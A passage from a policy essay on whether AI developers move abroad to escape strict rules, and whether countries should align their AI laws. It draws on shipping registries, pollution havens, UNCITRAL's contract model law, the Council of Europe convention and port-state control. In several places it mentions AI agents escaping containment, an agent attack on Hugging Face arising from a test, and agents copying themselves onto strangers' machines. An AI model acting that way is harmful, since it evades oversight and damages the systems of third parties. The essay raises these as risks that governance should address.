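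After China blocked the Meta-Manus deal, three other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, StepFun and DeepRoute.ai, were considering whether to dismantle their overseas holding structures, according to a report in The Information cited by Semafor. Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, expects that some future founders will instead set up abroad from the beginning. China would then have less leverage over their companies, and there would be no relocation to record.

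### Products that came late to Europe

Large American developers have often responded to European law by temporarily keeping a product out of Europe, which avoids a strict market but is not arbitrage.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy law |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Privacy law |
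| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that read images | September 2024 | Licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Regulatory uncertainty, mainly over privacy |

Agents have also reached the EU late. When OpenAI extended Operator from the United States to countries such as Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom in February 2025, it left out the EU. It did the same when it launched Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, that July.

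None of the four delays in the table had much to do with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Apple, for example, withheld its AI features from European iPhones, which the Digital Markets Act covers, but let Europeans use them on Macs, which that law doesn't cover. Although these delays are good evidence that developers react to law, it is hard to predict from them how developers will react to safety rules.

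A delay means Europeans get useful tools later than other people, but it can also protect them from faults that users elsewhere discover first. In December 2024, Apple's software wrongly summarised a BBC news alert for British iPhone users as reporting that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple suspended its summaries of news alerts in January 2025, two months before the features reached iPhones in the EU.

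Exit does not protect Europeans from agents that customers elsewhere are using.

### The search for a wider exodus

Single cases can mislead, and the best available figures for the whole industry concern the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found in 2021 that after it took effect, technology startups in the EU raised less money in fewer funding rounds, compared with American startups. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the law led about a third of the apps in Google's app store to disappear and halved the number of new ones.

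These effects are large, but they show companies giving up or never starting. The apps that disappeared from the store did not continue operating from countries with weaker rules. Investors who put less money into Europe may have put more into America, but the comparison can't show whether they did or just invested less overall.

Comparable measurements for AI safety rules don't seem to exist yet, and they would be hard to make because most of those rules are very new or not yet in force.

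Early signs from California suggest that the largest developers are staying. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state as a last resort if officials blocked the company's plan to change its corporate structure. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The next month, California's attorney general allowed the restructuring after obtaining several commitments from OpenAI, including one to remain in California.

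A company can gain from the possibility of moving without actually moving, because legislators may soften a bill for fear that developers will leave. This effect would not appear in statistics on departures. Nobody can say how often it happens, but California lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum fine before they passed it, and developers had lobbied hard against earlier bills.

### Ships that sail under other flags

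Shipowners can practice regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense because moving a ship to another country's registry costs almost nothing. Every merchant ship must be registered in some country, whose law governs safety and working conditions on board. Some countries, known as open registries, accept foreign-owned ships. A Greek owner can therefore register a tanker in Liberia while still running it from Athens and delivering oil to Rotterdam.

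Many shipowners change the law that governs their ships by registering them in another country. Ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands made up about 46 percent of the world fleet's carrying capacity at the start of 2024, according to the UN's trade and development body. This record suggests that most developers would do the same if they could change the law that governs their agents as easily.

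Safety was only one of the owners' reasons for choosing open registries, and perhaps not the main one. These registries also offer low taxes and let owners hire cheaper crews from anywhere. The popular flags are not the most dangerous. Under the Paris Memorandum, a 1982 agreement, port officials in Europe and Canada inspect foreign ships and detain unsafe ones until their owners fix them. In recent years, they have detained ships in roughly 2 to 4 percent of inspections for Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which is close to the average or better. The rate for Cameroon and Togo has been above 10 percent. Panama's rate lies in between, and in 2023 the country dropped from the agreement's white list of good flags to its grey list.

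Inspectors choose older and more suspicious ships more often, so these rates overstate the share of all ships that are unsafe. The gap between flags is still wide enough to distinguish two groups of owners. Most moved to registries that are cheap but reasonably well run, because a detained ship earns nothing and insurers want a good record. A smaller group moved to registries that do little vetting. Since 2022 this group has included the owners of many of the old tankers that carry Russian oil in defiance of Western sanctions.

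Ports have limited what shipowners gain by registering in a country with lax rules, because they apply their own standards to any ship that arrives, whatever flag it flies. The AI Act similarly applies to any agent on sale in Europe. But a ship has to dock somewhere to unload, while an agent can steal data without passing through any similar checkpoint. Clearview, for example, collects images of Europeans' faces from New York without passing through one.

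### Factories that stayed put

Polluting factories are at the other extreme, because moving one is slow and expensive. Economists have long tested the pollution haven hypothesis, the idea that strict environmental law drives dirty industries to lax countries. The American Clean Air Act is stricter in counties that exceed its pollution limits, so some companies faced tougher rules than others in the same industry. In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010), Rema Hanna used this difference to compare how much American multinationals expanded abroad from 1966 to 1999.

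The tougher rules caused the affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent, so regulation did push production out of the country, but only a modest amount. These companies did not favour developing countries, where environmental rules are usually weaker, presumably because they cared more about customers, skilled workers and reliable electricity than about finding the weakest law.

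Training a leading AI model is as hard to move to another country as a steelworks, while a finished agent is easier to move than a ship. Judging by shipping and heavy industry, any developers seeking weaker rules will probably move mainly their company registration, servers and tests.

### Choices that leave no trace

Tests are also the least documented. Uber's departure from San Francisco made the news because its cars had already caused a public row, but its arrival in Phoenix four months earlier drew much less attention. CBS News' *Arizona's relationship with Uber under scrutiny* describes emails, obtained by the Guardian, in which an Uber executive asked the governor's office to send someone "discreet" to tell the Phoenix police that tests were about to begin. Arizona law did not require anyone to inform the public. The governor's office called it "categorically false" that the tests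 were secret and pointed to news stories from 2016.

Passers-by can't see a developer testing an agent on rented servers in another country, the way they can see and photograph cars on public roads. The developer may never announce the test, and if the results are bad, it may never release the agent.

Suppose ten developers choose a country for its weak rules. Two move their headquarters there, three start their companies there, and five only rent servers there for tests. A researcher who counts relocations would find only two of the ten. Even those two would probably say they moved for talent or taxes, and that might be partly true.

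Weak rules also make accidents harder to count. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their crashes, while Arizona in 2018 required no more of them than of ordinary drivers. Comparing the two states' records of automated crashes might have made California look more dangerous because of its stricter rules. The same problem will arise with AI agents if Europe and California collect incident reports and permissive countries don't.

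California also makes companies count how often their automated systems hand over control to a human. The NTSB notes the criticism that a developer can improve its figures by making the system hand over control less readily, which may make the car less safe.

The absence of known cases is therefore fairly strong evidence that developers haven't moved abroad to sell agents, and weaker evidence than it looks that they haven't moved abroad to test them. A developer selling an agent to thousands of Europeans from El Salvador would have to advertise it, take payments and answer complaints, so somebody would have noticed. But the most serious known incident, the attack on Hugging Face, came from a test that OpenAI ran without moving anywhere.

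## Whether countries should align their laws or let them differ

Even if few developers have moved so far, governments have to decide whether to keep laws that differ. Common rules would leave developers little to gain from moving, but would also make it harder to find out which rules work.

### The case for difference

Around 1960, doctors in dozens of countries gave pregnant women a sedative called thalidomide. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept it off the market by asking for better evidence that it was safe. The drug injured roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American. If a single world regulator had made the mistake that most countries made, no country would have escaped. Governments elsewhere tightened their drug laws in response to the disaster.

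AI laws now differ enough that governments could learn from them in a similar way. The EU is about to make software companies strictly liable for injuries, while Japan still requires most victims to prove carelessness. In a few years, officials could compare how often agents hurt people in each place and how many useful agents went on sale. But they would have to count accidents in the same way, which Arizona and California did not do for self-driving cars. Governments that want to keep their own rules therefore have good reason to agree on what counts as an incident and when companies must report it.

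Common rules can spread the same mistake across countries, as may have happened in banking. Marwala, in the United Nations University article, treats the Basel Accords, under which many countries set similar capital requirements for banks, as a precedent for AI. The law professor Roberta Romano argued in 2014 that the accords had worsened the 2008 financial crisis. They required less capital for mortgages than for most business loans, so banks in many countries had the same reason to invest heavily in mortgages. A common safety test for agents could cause a similar problem if it missed something important and developers everywhere trained their models to pass it.

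Two countries may also disagree about risk without either being mistaken. Japan has a shrinking workforce and may accept more accidents in return for agents that fill vacant jobs. China bans virtual partners for minors, and a similar American law would probably face a free speech challenge. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) traces the law's authority to accountable procedures that a political community accepts as legitimate. Voters have less control over a global AI code negotiated by diplomats than over their own country's laws.

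Lancieri and colleagues describe a "benign fragmentation" in which countries keep different rules and companies still operate across borders. They think it can work well when compliance is fairly cheap and companies don't save much by selling one product everywhere. AI doesn't fit the second condition well. Many agents run on a handful of American and Chinese models, so hospitals in Osaka and Lyon may share a defect even if their countries' laws differ. Americans were protected by differences in drug law because their own law kept the drug out. Differences in AI law protect people in the same way only if a country keeps a model out, as happened for some months when Apple and Meta held products back from Europe.

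### The case for alignment

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a round island where each family builds the sea wall on its own land. The lowest stretch of wall determines whether the island floods, so extra height anywhere else is wasted. AI agents could create a similar problem, because an agent that escapes from a badly run test can attack computers anywhere.

The comparison is a little too pessimistic. Suppose each of ten countries has a 1 percent chance per year that an agent escapes from a developer there and causes serious damage abroad. The chance of at least one such escape in a year is about 9.6 percent. If nine of the countries adopt strict rules that cut their own risk to 0.1 percent and the tenth does nothing, the combined risk falls to about 1.9 percent, more than half of it from the tenth country.

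The weakest rule determines the risk for everyone only if developers move to the country that has it. The nine countries' rules were clearly worth having, but the risk would return to about its original level if their developers moved all their dangerous tests to the tenth country.

Complying with different rules also costs money. Marwala points out that large multinationals can pay lawyers to follow dozens of legal systems, while startups often can't. Legal differences may therefore protect the biggest developers from competition.

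An agent that works across borders also needs a way to determine which law to follow. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities: the law of the place where the agent operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, or where the people it affects live. In the battery case, the developer, the servers, the company and the customer were in four different countries.

An agent might work out which country's law applies from location data, information about its user and any relevant contracts, then look up the rules in a regularly updated database. Someone would have to test whether agents do this correctly. It is also unsettled whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose the law. But if the method worked, software could adapt to each country's law much more cheaply than a factory can, which would weaken the case for common rules.

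### How much of the harm stays at home

It can be right to let laws differ on some harms and align them on others. If a country lets landlords use a careless screening agent, the harm falls mostly on its own tenants, who can vote against the government that allowed it. But if it lets a developer test hacking agents without proper containment, it puts people abroad at risk. They can't vote there, so the government has less reason to change the rule.

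Countries can apply their own laws to agents built abroad, so where an agent was built matters less than it seems. For example, if someone in Seoul buys a badly tested charging agent from Argentina, South Korea doesn't have to wait for Argentina to change its rules.

Common rules matter most when the victim never dealt with the agent's owner and the victim's government had no chance to check the agent first. Examples include attacks on computers and agents that copy themselves onto strangers' machines. Laws on hiring or lending can differ with much less harm to outsiders. By this standard, governments should first align their rules on containing dangerous tests and reporting escapes, but they have mostly started with other rules.

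### A model law for contracts

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, six years after Czechia proposed that the commission's staff look into AI and self-executing contracts. A model law is a text that countries can copy into their own law, with changes if they like, and it is not binding in a country until the legislature there enacts it.

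Under UNCITRAL's text, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it. The parties can agree on how to attribute automated actions. If they don't, an action counts as the act of the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected, so the order for forty batteries would be the customer's.

Under Article 8, the seller can't rely on the order if the customer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the customer didn't expect it. The $200 limit helps the customer meet the first condition. The second depends on whether a seller should notice that one household has ordered forty batteries. Article 8 is more favorable to the customer than the majority's approach in Singapore's *Quoine* case, which focused on what a programmer actually knew.

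But Article 8 is optional for countries, and the parties can agree to exclude it. Two countries could both adopt the model law and still give the battery customer opposite answers.

The law covers only contracts, according to the guide UNCITRAL (2025) published with it. In 2023 the negotiators discussed draft principles on liability, but the final text does not settle who pays when an agent injures someone.

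UNCITRAL's September overview (2026) has no column for the new model law, so it records no enactments of it. Earlier texts spread widely, though slowly. More than 90 countries, including China and El Salvador, have enacted the 1996 model law on electronic commerce, and South Korea's rule on automatically sent messages follows it closely. The Commonwealth has written its own model law to help members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

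### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists twenty countries and the EU as signatories. Of the five legal systems, the EU has ratified the treaty, the United States and Japan have signed but not ratified it, and China and South Korea have done neither.

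The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Eunews, 2024). The EU ratified it in May 2026, and Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026). No other country had ratified it by early November.

The Council of Europe (2024) convention binds governments, not companies. Governments must apply its principles to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second.

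The EU will apply the principles to companies through the AI Act, so ratification adds little for a developer that already has to follow the Act. The EU's declaration refers to AI that companies sell or use in the EU, so it doesn't clearly cover a European company that tests a risky agent on people in Kenya.

The convention does not cover research on systems that are not yet available, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might fall under that exception if agents exposed people's private messages, but probably not if they only damaged a company's servers.

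Governments must provide remedies for human rights violations, but only as far as their other international obligations require and their own legal systems allow. They must also report, within two years of joining, on what they have done. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the convention's principles "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they may be hard to enforce. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) makes a similar criticism of the rule on private companies. The criticism is fair, but the treaty would probably have attracted fewer signatures with firmer duties.

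### Standards and agent identities

Engineers may agree on technical standards sooner than diplomats agree on common rules. These standards are voluntary unless a law or a large customer requires them. Marwala wants countries to recognise one another's core safety standards and base their laws on international ones, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Developers would keep "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained, tested and monitored each model.

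If countries recognized each other's passports for AI agents, a country with few AI experts could check an agent's passport instead of building its own testing agency. The passport would be useful only if it predicted how the agent behaves after release. Anthropic's vending machine agent did well in one office and badly in another, so current tests may not be good enough to predict this. Mutual recognition would also spread any mistake in a passport to every country that accepts it.

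Companies have begun work on shared protocols. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts joint software projects, has launched an association for agent standards, which include ways for agents to identify themselves and show what they have permission to do. Huawei and Lenovo have joined, according to Geopolitechs. These standards help agents work together, but they don't give someone harmed by an agent a legal claim against anyone.

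Reliable identities for AI agents could still help victims more than a common liability rule, because victims need somebody to sue under any country's law. Governments could each run their own registry, like the one China plans, and share entries instead of building a single world registry. Police can trace foreign number plates in a similar way. UNCITRAL's 2022 model law on recognising digital identities across borders could help, though it was written for people and organisations, not software.

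Governments have not agreed on such a system for agents, and it would matter only if banks, websites and hosting companies turned away unregistered agents.

### What ports do with foreign ships

In 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a Liberian-registered tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. France suffered the damage, although Liberia was responsible for the ship's safety certificates. The Paris Memorandum on inspecting foreign ships, a practice known as port-state control, followed four years later. A country has power over the ships in its ports, so it can inspect them without permission from the country where they are registered.

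An inspector first looks at the ship's certificates and general condition. If something seems wrong, the inspector examines the ship more thoroughly and can detain it. The countries share their results, so a ship with a bad record faces more inspections throughout the region. After repeated detentions, the countries can ban the ship from all their ports.

Ships from countries that never joined the safety treaties get no better treatment than other ships. China, Japan and South Korea belong to a similar arrangement, the Tokyo Memorandum, while the United States runs its own inspections. Strict countries can therefore protect themselves without persuading lenient ones to change.

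For agents, the closest equivalent to a port is a business whose services they need:

- **Payment firms** could reject purchases by agents without a registered owner, or enforce spending limits themselves. A card company that enforced the $200 limit would have stopped the battery order. Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes in 2025 that help shops recognise approved agents.
- **Cloud hosts** could verify who rents their computers and cut off an agent that attacks others. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies check the identities of foreign customers.
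- **Platforms**, such as app stores and online shops, could admit only agents that identify themselves. *Amazon v. Perplexity* shows how hard this is when an agent works through the customer's own browser and its developer refuses to label it.

These checks would work much better on commercial agents than on criminal ones, which can use stolen cards and hijacked computers. Checking identities would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, since OpenAI's identity was already well known. Someone would have needed to inspect how OpenAI contained its test, which is harder than checking a certificate.

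Ports also enforce detailed treaties on matters such as lifeboats and hulls. No such treaty exists for agents, so each payment firm or platform would have to invent its own standard. A shipowner can appeal against a detention and claim compensation if it was unjustified, but a small developer that a card company blocks by mistake may have no comparable right.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

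The countries with the leading models are each other's main rivals. A rule that slows dangerous research hurts one of them more if the other ignores it, and neither can easily see what happens in the other's data centres. Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to protect their independence in computing power and training data, and to cooperate where it brings economic benefits.

Merger control has been cited as a precedent for aligning laws. Countries made their merger reviews more similar because any one country could block a large international merger, which was expensive for everyone. That cooperation is now breaking down as governments pay more attention to industrial policy and self-reliance.

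China wants its agents to run on domestic chips and operating systems. Geopolitechs warns that if American and Chinese agents become completely incompatible, AI could fragment worldwide, much as the internet has. A Chinese shop might then be unable to verify who an American customer's agent was acting for.

Rivals can still agree where neither gives up an advantage. The United States and China both belonged to UNCITRAL when it adopted the contract law by consensus. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs suggests that a basic consensus on activity logs, permissions and risk controls is necessary even if full agreement is impossible. The two countries could also sensibly agree to warn each other promptly about escaped agents, since each benefits from hearing early about an attack that could reach its own computers.

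However, agreement between countries isn't always good for safety. Lancieri and colleagues think the greatest danger is that companies will persuade governments everywhere to adopt the same weak rules. Developers would then have no need to move to another country to avoid strict ones.

### Military exemptions

A developer may find weaker rules without moving to another country, because some AI laws exempt military and national security uses. The EU AI Act exempts AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar exemption. The Council of Europe's convention does not cover national defence and lets governments exempt national security.

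Under the AI Act, an agent that ranks emergency calls for a city's ambulances is high-risk. A version that ranks wounded soldiers for evacuation is exempt if it has no civilian use, even if both run on the same model. A developer that sells one system for both purposes must follow the Act.

Governments want to keep military systems secret, and armed forces have their own rules, including the laws of war. But an agent that escapes from a military test can reach the same civilian computers as any other agent, and its victims may find it harder to learn what happened. SecurityWeek says that when international tensions are high, a government can describe almost anything as a matter of national security.

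Governments have started to address one part of this gap. UN talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014, and in November 2026 governments there agreed to start drafting international rules. They did not decide whether the rules would be binding, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. Rules on weapons might not cover military agents that manage supplies, gather intelligence or break into computers.
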